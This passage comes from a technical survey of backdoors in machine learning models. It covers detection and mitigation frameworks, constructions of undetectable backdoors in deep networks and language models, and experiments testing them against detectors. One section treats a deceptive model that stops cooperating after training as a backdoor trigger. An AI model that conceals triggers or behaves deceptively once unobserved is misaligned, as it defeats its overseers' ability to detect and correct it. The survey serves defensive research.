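where ∨ means "or" and adjacent variables are joined by "and". Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, which is the same function. Read's formula follows this pattern for any n, and every gate in it sees every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. No gate does anything unusual on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might have to rewrite the formula first.

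They most want to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Their candidate is polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to polynomial-size formulas. Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can learn these if computing discrete cube roots, a problem related to breaking RSA encryption, is hard. Whether the class is efficiently defendable is Question 7.1 of the paper. It was unanswered in the 2025 version, and no answer seems to have appeared since.

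Experimenters have pursued the same goal, without proofs, under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) explains that, unlike ordinary backdoor detection, it doesn't assume a particular cause of the strange behavior, such as a rare codeword. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how well a set of trusted examples accounts for a model's behavior on a new input. In tests on backdoored language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98, meaning a random triggered input looked more suspicious than a random ordinary one at least 98% of the time. The method also worked when attackers had disguised the model's internal activations well enough to defeat other detectors. These results concern particular attacks, so they don't conflict with the impossibility theorem.

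### Deceptive models

ARC is interested in the game because it is analogous to deceptive alignment. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, D is the training distribution, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

ARC argues that ε is probably below the VC threshold in this case. If developers use about as many training examples as the model has parameters, and the VC dimension d is similar, then a deceptive model with ε well above 1/d would misbehave many times during training, and training would correct it. Under these assumptions, the defender appears to have the advantage according to the statistical theorem.

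Christiano and colleagues nevertheless doubt that relearning would work against deception. A deceptive model's trigger is a clue that training is over, not a random input. New models trained in much the same way might become deceptive for the same reasons, and a majority vote among them would then fail to catch the misbehavior. ARC suggests studying other versions of the game, such as one where the attacker chooses the trigger subject to a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or one where the defender can see a record of the attacker's computation. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew the full key K could compute the correct answer at z and compare it with the actual output.

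They think mechanistic defenses are more promising, though they had few examples in 2024. The part of a model that recognizes the end of training would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs, so a defender might detect that part without knowing the trigger. ARC has since concentrated on the more general problem of explaining how networks produce their outputs. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC*, written that year, he put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything neural networks do, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network to show the behavior.

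A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a search for explanations has limited capacity, so it has to leave out many details that don't affect a model's performance. Scheming may not affect performance in training either, so there would have to be some reason for the search to cover scheming and not the other details. This problem also affects runtime detection.

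## Removing a backdoor without finding it, from 1990

A buyer who can neither find a backdoor nor recognize its triggers may still be able to use the model safely by processing its answers in a way that works whether or not it has a backdoor. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues compared this kind of mitigation to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir. The underlying technique comes from research on unreliable computer programs.

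### Correcting a program with its own answers

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is right on most inputs and wrong on some unknown ones. The simplest case is a linear target, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), on a domain where numbers wrap around, such as the integers modulo 1,000. To find f(x), the user draws a random number r, runs the program g on two inputs and subtracts:

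g(x + r) − g(r)

Suppose f(x) = 37x modulo 1,000 and the program is wrong at x = 123. With r = 540, the user asks for f(663), which is 531, and f(540), which is 980. The difference is −449, or 551 modulo 1,000, which is the correct value of f(123).

For any x, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the domain. If g is wrong on a share ε of the domain, each of the two queries hits an error with probability ε, so a run fails with probability at most 2ε. The user repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common answer. With ε = 1% and 11 runs, the chance that six or more fail is at most about 3 in 100 million.

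Each run queries different inputs, which the user picks at random after the model is fixed, so the runs fail independently even if an adversary placed every error deliberately. Majority voting over reruns of the same input wouldn't help, because a deterministic model repeats its mistake every time. The bound also holds at every x, including one picked by an attacker who knows exactly where g is wrong.

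In the earlier example, an adversary with a 1% error budget did 10 units of expected harm per query by erring on all the dangerous inputs. If the target had been linear on such a domain, 11 votes would have cut the expected harm to at most 0.0000003 units.

The random shift has to randomize the whole input. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, describes an unreliable calculator whose user computes x + y as (x + r) + (y − r). This works if the calculator's errors are scattered at random. But the two shifted numbers always have the same sum, so an adversary can defeat the method by corrupting every pair with that sum. Modulo 1,000, only one pair in 1,000 has that sum. The user can prevent this by shifting the numbers by independent amounts r and s, and computing (x + r) + (y + s) − (r + s), with the last subtraction done by hand.

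Recovering the correct answers depends on knowing that f is linear, because a low error rate alone isn't enough to determine which of two possible targets is the true one. Two different linear functions on such a domain disagree on at least half of all inputs, so at most one of them can be within 25% of g. The user doesn't need to know which linear function f is.

The same idea works for polynomials. Let f be a polynomial of degree d in n variables, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. The user draws a random direction b and queries the model at d + 1 points on a line through the input x*:

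x* + b, x* + 2b, …, x* + (d + 1)b

Each queried point is uniformly random by itself. Along the line, f is a polynomial in one variable, so d + 1 correct values determine it, including its value at x*. If the model's error rate is at most 1/(3(d + 1)), all the values in a run are correct at least two thirds of the time, and a majority vote over repeated runs gives the right answer with high probability. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients, yet each run needs only four queries. But the error budget is tighter, at one in 12 for a cubic. Gemmell, Lipton, Rubinfeld and colleagues (1991) extended the self-correction of polynomials to the rational numbers.

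### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomized smoothing needs no algebra, only the assumption that similar inputs have similar correct answers. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. Suppose the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that the smoothed model h̃ satisfies

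|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

for any original model, however malicious. A trigger that moves the input by much less than σ therefore barely changes the output.

Smoothing also blurs correct answers. If inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The bound on triggers doesn't depend on these conditions, so a buyer who doubts them can measure the smoothed model's accuracy instead.

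In the paper's example, L is at most d^(−3/4), the original average error is ε and σ is ε·d^(1/4). The error then at most triples, and an attacker has to flip on the order of √d binary inputs to change the output much. But the constants are poor. With a million inputs and ε = 1%, the theorem limits the change in output to 1/4 only for triggers of length 0.02 or less, and flipping a single input from −1 to 1 is already a change of length 2.

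Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a more useful bound for classifiers in 2019. As Alam and Saalmann state it, if a share p of the noisy copies get the same answer, moving the input by less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can't change the smoothed answer. That distance is 2.3σ when 99% of the copies agree, but only 0.25σ when 60% do.

The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is. A trainer who knows the noise level σ can use a larger trigger, or protect a signature with an error-correcting code so that the model still recognizes it despite the noise. Defeating such a backdoor might take so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

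The more basic objection, raised earlier, is that a trainer can corrupt the entire neighborhood of a chosen input. In 100 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of a ball-shaped domain contains 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so corrupting it uses practically none of the error budget. The smoothed model then gives stable but wrong answers around that input. Goldwasser and colleagues add that data poisoners can also defeat smoothing, even when an honest party trains the model.

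### Making the attacker's choice irrelevant

The 2024 paper defines a backdoor very broadly, as any procedure that adversarially picks one of the many functions whose error rate is within the budget. This covers secret triggers, but also a tax-fraud detector with a hidden whitelist of people whose returns always pass.

Goldwasser and colleagues base their definition of security on what they call canonicalization. The defender specifies a canonical distribution of clean models, which may depend on the data distribution D but not on the suspect model. It could be the distribution of models that honest training would produce. A mitigator queries the suspect model, may also use clean labeled examples from D, and outputs a new model. It is secure if two conditions hold for every suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀:

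- The new model has an error rate of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.
- The new model's distribution is almost the same as the canonical one.

The attacker can still choose any model within the budget, but every choice leads to practically the same result. A buyer who would trust a model from the canonical distribution should therefore trust this one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that differential privacy uses a similar argument, that people can safely share their data if the output would be almost the same without it.

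This guarantees that the attacker didn't choose where the mistakes are. Canonical models still make mistakes, so the answer on any particular input could be wrong, and some mistakes could fall on harmful inputs, as unintended errors sometimes do.

The definition uses the ordinary accuracy test in place of assumptions about who trained the suspect model or how. The buyer can measure the model's error rate, so the only security assumption is about D.

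A buyer with enough clean data could always ignore the suspect model and train a new one, so mitigation is only worthwhile if it takes far fewer resources than retraining. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local mitigator produces only the clean answer for one input x*, which can take far less work.

### Targets built from a few strong parities

The strongest result in the paper is a global mitigator for functions of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the bits. The function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value. The result assumes uniformly random inputs and true labels close to some τ-heavy function h.

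Suppose that h and the suspect model both have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². Then they are close enough that no parity's weight differs between them by more than τ/3. A parity that h uses has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and one that h doesn't use has at most τ/3, so the attacker can't hide a real parity or fake one.

The mitigator finds the strong parities with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm of 1989, which queries the model at chosen inputs and takes polynomial time. It keeps the list of parities, discards the model and estimates the weights from clean labeled examples. The algorithm finds the same list for every model within the budget, so nothing else the attacker did can affect the result. Even someone with unlimited computing power could learn almost nothing about the attacker's choice from the mitigated model. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption,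 although the backdoor the mitigator removes may be one that no efficient test can find.

For yes-or-no labels, the error rate must be at most (τ/12)². A decision tree of depth k is 2^(1−k)-heavy, which gives these budgets:

| Depth of the true decision tree | Smallest weight τ | Largest error budget | Clean tests to verify it (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 in 2,304 | 6,900 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1 in 36,864 | 110,000 |
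| 10 | 1/512 | 1 in 38 million | 113 million |

A somewhat looser budget might be possible, but this technique wouldn't work with one as loose as τ² in mean squared error. At that level, the attacker could delete a parity of weight τ from the model, and the mitigator's list would depend on which parity was missing.

Mitigation can take much less computation than learning. For functions that depend on only log n of their n input bits, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, but computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. Unlike a learner that sees only random examples, the mitigator can query the suspect model on inputs the defender chooses.

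### Linear and polynomial targets over real numbers

The 2024 paper gives local mitigators for models that predict a quantity from real-valued inputs. These mitigators assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known convex region and that the true labels are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial.

The 1990 trick fails on such a region because the region doesn't wrap around. If u is a random point in the region, x* − u is not uniform and may fall outside the region. Instead, the mitigator draws a uniform point x, follows the line from x* through x to the boundary, and picks a second point x′ on that line. It picks the distance r from x* to x′ with probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, because picking x′ uniformly along the line would put too many points near x*. If x* is the center of a ball, half of such points would lie within half the radius, where a uniform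 distribution over the ball puts only 2⁻ⁿ of its weight. With the right density, x and x′ are each uniform over the region, so the model is probably accurate at both. The mitigator then extends the straight line through the model's two values back to x*, repeats this many times, and takes the median of the results.

With a linear target and an error budget of at most 1%, 6,400 pairs of queries are enough to keep the failure probability below one in 100 million, regardless of the number of variables, n. The mitigator needs no clean labeled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch requires about n of them.

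The drawback is that the method loses precision in high dimensions, where x and x′ both tend to lie near the boundary, close together and far from x*. For n = 1,000, this is roughly like extending a line back one meter from two points a millimeter apart. To guarantee an answer within δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs, which is 0.00005 for n = 1,000 and δ = 1.

The attacker can also bias the answer by choosing where it falls within ±δ. Goldwasser and colleagues remove this bias for linear targets whose labels contain only benign, symmetric noise. Their improved mitigator estimates the bias by comparing the model's outputs with clean labels, then subtracts it. It then sorts the resulting estimates into batches and averages the batch medians, which they show is robust under Huber contamination when the data are symmetric. The mitigator needs about √n·ln n clean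 examples. The attacker can no longer shift the expected answer but can still make individual answers more variable.

For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on each line and requires ε to be at most 1/(20d). Errors can now grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, which is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for a cubic polynomial in 100 variables. The model would then need to be accurate to 15 decimal places for the mitigator's answer to be within 1 of the correct value, which is close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, at about 16 significant digits.

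Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the answer has to match the true polynomial. Compare the constant 0 with the degree-d polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) on a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. They differ by 1 at the center, but when n is large they are nearly equal almost everywhere else. With n = 10,000 and d = 4, they differ by less than 0.0001 on all but about 2 × 10⁻²² of the ball's volume. A model that always outputs 0 closely matches both, so the correct value at the center can't be determined from its answers. An adversary can therefore do damage with tiny inaccuracies on ordinary inputs as well as large errors on rare ones.

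### When mitigation costs as much as retraining

No mitigator that only queries the model can work for every input distribution and still be much more efficient than retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009. Being able to query the true label of any input gives almost no advantage to a learner that has to cope with every possible distribution, because the learner could instead collect a large random labeled sample and treat it as the full set of inputs. It would know every label in that set, so it could answer its own queries.

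A mitigator that receives a perfectly honest model is in the same position as that learner, because its queries return true labels. If the mitigator were fast for every distribution, it would give an equally fast way to learn from random examples alone.

The argument fails when the mitigator only has to handle uniform inputs, because a finite sample is very different from a uniform distribution over the whole domain. In that setting, queries can help a great deal. Cryptographers widely believe that learning a parity from noisy random examples is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can learn one efficiently using queries.

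Uniform inputs alone are not enough, however, because mitigation also needs targets whose values at different inputs constrain one another. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each of the 2ⁿ inputs. Querying the model at one input then provides no information about any other, so a mitigator can only memorize the labels it has seen and guess the rest. If it uses k clean examples and q queries, with neither more than a quarter of all inputs, a learner without the model can do as well with about 2(k + q) examples.

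Both results concern mitigators that treat the model as a black box. A mitigator that reads the weights might do better, though the obfuscation proof from the same year shows that reading the code doesn't always help a defender.

### The two games of 2024

Christiano and colleagues' detection game and the mitigation framework appeared within months of each other, and they give opposite answers to the question of what the attacker controls:

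| | Detection game | Secure mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input distribution and the target | The attacker | Nature |
| Who picks the input to be classified | Chance | The attacker |
| True labels | Match a function in the class exactly | May be noisy |
| Defender's access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Clean labeled examples | None | Some methods use them |
| Success | Telling a trigger from an ordinary input | An answer that hardly depends on which model the attacker supplied |

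Neither framework lets the attacker control both the target and the input. Christiano and colleagues draw the triggering input at random, while Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose it but require a target with known structure.

The mitigation framework is closer to the loan example, where Snoogle's customers choose what they submit and Snoogle doesn't decide who deserves a loan. The framework's goal is also easier in one respect, because the defender never has to recover the correct answer at x*. But its mitigators cover only three families of targets, while the detection theorem covers every class of functions with a small enough VC dimension.

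### Whether real tasks have the structure

The main objection to mitigation is that it requires the true labels to have the structure. Designing a neural network to compute a polynomial doesn't help if the correct answers don't follow one. To self-correct a diagnosis, a hospital would need a way to generate random but typical X-rays whose correct diagnoses together determine the diagnosis for the patient's X-ray. Nobody has found such a relation. Real inputs are also far from uniform. And a buyer who knows the target is linear may have little reason to hire a company to learn it.

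Goldwasser and colleagues reply that their assumption concerns nature, which the attacker doesn't control, and that machine learning usually relies on some prior knowledge about the data. The guarantee doesn't apply if the assumption is false, but in some cases the buyer can test the assumption. Kong and Valiant showed in 2018 how to estimate from relatively few samples whether labels are close to linear, under certain conditions. For some global mitigators, it might also be possible to prove that an accurate output implies the required structure. Without such a proof, a high score would show only that the mitigated model is accurate on average, which is little evidence of how it behaves on the inputs an attacker cares about.

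This reply makes the threat model reasonable, but it doesn't show that the method applies to images, medical records or text. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence and leaves open whether the method would also work for broader families of targets common in real data. The question was still open in April 2026, when Alam and Saalmann recorded two versions of it from Vafa's lecture. The first is what mathematical structure mitigation requires, and the second is whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. They also list combining self-correction with smoothing as a possibility.

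### Mitigation without detection in generative models

Mitigation might be easier than detection in principle as well as in special cases. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied a defender who trains a model honestly and an attacker who then submits inputs meant to fool it. The defender can either reject bad inputs (detection) or answer them correctly (mitigation). For classification, they proved that a task allows detection exactly when it allows mitigation.

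The equivalence fails for generative tasks. In classification, mitigation allows detection because a defender who can compute a trustworthy label can compare it with the model's label and raise an alarm if they differ. In a generative task, two different outputs can both be correct, so the comparison is no longer informative. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible, assuming that certain advanced forms of encryption, proof systems and digital signatures exist. Their mitigator uses significantly fewer samples than the original training.

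In October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss published a reworked version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, that focuses on computing power. They proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that a defense that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defense that publishes a fixed model. This is a theoretical argument for local mitigation, which also runs after the input arrives. The result doesn't directly apply to Snoogle, because the defender in the paper's setting trained the model and has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

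## Undetectable backdoors in deep networks and language models, 2024 to 2026

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Honest weights in such a network follow a known distribution, so it is clear what a backdoored model has to resemble. But nobody can write down the distribution of a trained deep network's weights. Everyone who has tried to extend the proofs has therefore had to choose what counts as an honest deep network, and that choice largely determines how much a buyer can learn from the guarantee.

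### Networks that are already obfuscated

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest extension, covering both deep networks and language models. Efficient testers cannot detect its backdoors, even with all the weights. The result relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which the 2024 impossibility proof for runtime detection also uses. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the construction hides the backdoor in a Boolean circuit equivalent to the network, then converts the circuit back into a network.

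Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even the honestly generated models in this construction contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer who expected an ordinary trained network could reject both the honest and the backdoored versions for that reason, so the theorem matters mainly where a trainer has an accepted reason to obfuscate, such as protecting a trade secret. Obfuscation doesn't change what a circuit computes, so it should have little effect on accuracy. It does make the model larger and slower, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical.

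Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models. Eggen and colleagues write that no efficient adversary, even one with access to the weights, can elicit the backdoor behavior, but that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. Like the signature backdoor of 2022, it makes the trigger harder to find than the mechanism.

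### Noise as a disguise

Anyone can upload a pre-trained image classifier to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied an uploader who takes an honestly trained classifier and alters weights in its last, fully connected layers. Let w be the original weights leading into one unit of such a layer. The proof compares two altered versions:

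Reference model: w + η

Backdoored model: w + η + ξs

Here η is independent normal noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, and ξ is a random multiplier with variance σ². All the altered units in a layer share the secret direction s, which has only a few nonzero coordinates. Ordinary images produce almost no signal along s. A triggered image, which differs from the original by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels in any pixel, produces a strong signal that the altered weights carry through to the attacker's chosen class.

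The reference model serves as the honest model, so Choudhary and colleagues first have to show that it is harmless. A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If that class leads by 3 points and the noise moves each score by less than 1.5, the prediction can't change. They use this argument to prove that small enough noise preserves nearly all predictions. In their tests, the reference models agreed with the originals on 97.2% to 99.97% of images and lost at most 0.24 percentage points of accuracy.

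The second part is a reduction from sparse PCA, the problem behind the 2022 ReLU backdoor. The tester also gets the original weights w. Subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves vectors that are either standard normal or have extra variance σ²/τ² along s. An algorithm for sparse PCA could therefore multiply its input vectors by τ, add them to w and run the tester on the resulting model. A working tester would thus solve a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The argument extends to several layers, one at a time.

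This guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. A tester's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider, but the proof gives no rate because the planted clique conjecture it relies on doesn't give one.

### Nine configurations

Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a larger one (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT). The datasets were CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The figures are averages over ten runs.

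| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Drop (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 6.1 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 8.5 | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 0.2 | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 5.9 | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 9.1 | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 1.4 | 95.5% |
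| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 7.9 | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 7.0 | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 0.4 | 70.8% |

The attack was reliable on CIFAR-10 but much less so on traffic signs, where its success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points across runs.

Three published detectors then examined 90 backdoored models and 90 reference models. Their mean advantage was 0.12, measured as the gap between the shares of backdoored and reference models they flagged, where guessing would be expected to give 0. This mean averages absolute gaps over groups of ten models, which overstates the performance of some detectors and hides a difference between them. In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored models and 31 reference models, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, which looks like a weak but real signal, and its advantage reached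 0.50 in two of the nine configurations. All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, and none searches the weights for a planted direction, so their failure is limited evidence about tests that do.

Fine-tuning the altered layers on about 400 to 700 clean images weakened the backdoor in some models but not others. On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time on ConvNet and ViT after 20 passes through the data, while its success rate on ResNet-18 fell to 40.3%. On SVHN, the success rate on ResNet-18 fell to 3.1%. Clean accuracy often recovered after a single pass, whether or not the backdoor survived, so a buyer could easily take the recovery as a sign that the backdoor was gone.

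### What the lost accuracy means

The signature backdoor of 2022 adds almost nothing to a model's error rate, but this one raises ResNet-18's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 13.2% to 21.7%. The extra errors are a side effect of disturbing the weights. They use up error budget without helping the attacker, because they fall on ordinary images that the attacker has no particular interest in. The deliberate harm still comes from triggered images, which almost never turn up by chance.

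In this case the error budget constrains the attacker. A buyer who tolerates 15% error would accept the original ResNet-18, at 86.8% accuracy, and reject the backdoored one, at 78.3%. A buyer who knew that honest training reaches 86.8% could tell the two accuracies apart with about 210 labeled images, at 95% confidence either way. But an uploader can advertise 78%, and a buyer with nothing to compare it with would have no reason to object. Telling the two vision transformers apart in the same way would take nearly 70,000 images, more than CIFAR-10 contains.

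The accuracy loss is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the reference model, their accuracies must be nearly equal. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they differ by 8.5 points.

The likely explanation is that the experiments used a much stronger signal than the proof allows. For t altered units with d weights each and a secret direction involving k coordinates, the theorem requires σ²/τ² to be well below k√(ln d/t), which is about 15 in these networks. The experiments used ratios from about 4,100 to 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues note that σ²/τ² does not grow faster than k as layers get wider, and they regard this as compatible with a condition that concerns only the limit. In the actual models, though, the tester in the proof could easily detect the signal. In ConvNet's main altered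 layer, the noise changes 4,096 weights per unit, for a total variance of 4,096τ², and the secret component adds at least as much again. Someone with the original weights and the noise level could detect it by measuring the size of the change. Detection is harder for a buyer who has only the uploaded model, and neither the theorem nor the experiments establish how much such a buyer could find.

Eggen and colleagues object to the reference model because no ordinary training process produces weights with this noise added. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its behavior, so a sound detector must pass a noisy copy that behaves like the clean original. This is true of detectors that must never reject a harmless model, but a repository is free to reject some. If hardly any honest developers add noise to finished weights,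 a repository could refuse every model that shows signs of it and turn away few harmless ones.

### Directions that training already supplies

Eggen and colleagues avoid artificial noise by using a direction the network has already learned. Any network that separates deer from horses has a direction in its internal representation that leads from one to the other. Their backdoor increases the variance of the final weights along a sparse version of that direction, so a trigger can more easily make the network classify a deer as a horse. The change is in the output layer and does not alter the architecture.

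This construction has no proof of undetectability. The secret direction isn't random, and a tester could estimate it, so the sparse PCA argument doesn't apply. Eggen and colleagues instead conjecture that no practical test can distinguish the altered weights from those of an honest model, since training leaves many strong directions in the weights and one more should not stand out. The conjecture assumes a tester who cannot train clean models for comparison. It also depends on how strongly the attacker amplifies the direction, and they have no well-defined range for the amplification. For now, the backdoor is "undetectable" in the older sense that the available defenses failed.

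Neural Cleanse never identified the backdoor across 16 pairs of source and target classes on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Pruning, clipping the weights and adding noise sometimes reduced its success rate, once to 35%, but did not reliably remove the backdoor.

The reported success rates overstate the backdoor's effect, because the same triggers also work on clean models. On average over the 16 pairs, backdoored models assigned triggered images to the target class 93% of the time and clean models did so 53% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for about 40 points. In one pair of tissue types, the clean transformer already misclassified 96% of triggered images. The paper calls the loss of clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for most of the transformers, but the accuracy of one ResNet-18 fell from 93% to 84%.

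### A hidden vector that the first layer nearly cancels

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the tester's computing power. Their models have the form

F(x) = g(Ax)

where x is a list of n whole numbers, A is a matrix that compresses it to m numbers, and g is the rest of the network. The entries of A are independent standard normal values, and training never changes them. Compressing data this way is a standard technique because it roughly preserves the distances between data points.

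The dishonest trainer samples A together with a secret vector z, whose n entries are all +1 or −1, so that A nearly cancels z. For a typical vector of this kind, each entry of Az would be about √n in size. For the secret one, the entries are smaller by a factor of about 2^(n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the rest of the network receives practically the same numbers for x and x + z.

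This attack makes a large change to an input while barely changing the output, whereas the usual attack, like the triggers of 2022, makes a small change to the input and gets a very different output. A system that checks for altered records by comparing a model's outputs would therefore miss the alteration. The key works on every input, but its holder can't freely choose which two inputs will match. The partner of x is always x plus z or a multiple of z, so the holder can't make one person's photograph match another's. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger forms of control.

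### Counting the vectors

The proof of undetectability starts from the fact that matrices without a backdoor also nearly cancel some vectors. Let N(A) be the number of ±1 vectors, out of 2ⁿ, that such a matrix A nearly cancels. If q is the chance that one row nearly cancels a given vector, all m rows do so with probability qᵐ, so the average of N(A) is 2ⁿqᵐ. This average is 1 when q = 2^(−n/m), and doubling q raises it to 2ᵐ. A slightly looser threshold therefore gives a typical matrix without a backdoor a huge number of these vectors.

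Choosing z first and then a matching A produces a slightly different distribution from drawing A honestly. It multiplies each matrix's honest probability by N(A), the number of vectors A nearly cancels, and then rescales, because each of those vectors is another way to arrive at A. Suppose there were only two possible matrices, equally likely under honest sampling, one with 90 such vectors and the other with 110. The dishonest trainer would produce them 45% and 55% of the time, a total variation distance of 0.05. If both had 100, the two distributions would be identical.

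Everything therefore depends on how much N(A) varies from one matrix to another. Writing E for the average over honest matrices, Bogdanov and colleagues use the bound

total variation distance ≤ √( ½ · ln( E[N²] / E[N]² ) )

In comparable cryptographic systems, symmetry keeps the count constant or nearly so. Ordinary arithmetic on real numbers has less symmetry, because similar vectors give similar outputs. Most of the variation still comes from nearly perpendicular pairs of vectors, which are only weakly related but extremely numerous. When m is large and n is much larger, the ratio inside the logarithm exceeds 1 by at most about (m/n)·log(n/m), so the distance is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

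The distance ε between the honest and backdoored models limits how well any tester can tell them apart, even with all the weights and unlimited time. It also limits the loss of accuracy, since a measurable drop would distinguish the models. If honest training gives 99% accuracy, the backdoored model has at least 99% minus ε. Inserting the backdoor changes only how the first layer is sampled, not the training data or any later step.

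A simple test that sums the squared entries of A comes close to the limit. For an honest matrix, the sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). A planted matrix has almost no variance along z, so its sum is lower by about m, or √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the shift is 0.07 standard deviations, and if the two cases were equally likely, a tester would be right about 51.4% of the time.

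Such an advantage is not negligible by cryptographic standards, and it accumulates across models. If one trainer independently planted backdoors in 1,000 models, the combined total would shift by about 2.2 standard deviations. The guarantee therefore gives less protection to a trainer who supplies a whole industry than to one who delivers a single model.

### Backdoor strength

Since honest models also have vectors that A nearly cancels, the trainer's only advantage is knowing one. Bogdanov and colleagues measure what this knowledge is worth by the backdoor's strength:

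strength = (smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance between x and x + z)

The outsider has the full model and may pick any two different inputs. A strength above 1 means that the key lets its holder do something nobody else can. An outsider with unlimited computation could search for z, so no backdoor would have a strength above 1 against them. The key is therefore valuable only against people whose computation is limited, although even an outsider with unlimited computation could not tell whether the trainer planted anything.

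The second half, like the proof for the 2022 Fourier backdoor, assumes that standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case. If someone found an efficient algorithm for these problems, this backdoor would still be provably concealed, unlike the Fourier one, but outsiders might be able to do everything the key holder can.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor has a strength below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This means an outsider can efficiently produce better adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had not analyzed what an attacker without the key could achieve. Their proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but in this construction the key does not give its owner special power over the model.

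The new backdoor's strength is at least of order 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by the distortion that the later layers introduce. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the bound before dividing by distortion is about 10²⁷, ignoring constants. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small number (commonly 0.01) instead of setting them to zero, can reduce this bound by a factor of 100 per layer. At that rate, fourteen layers would bring the guaranteed strength below 1.

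### Three constraints on the network

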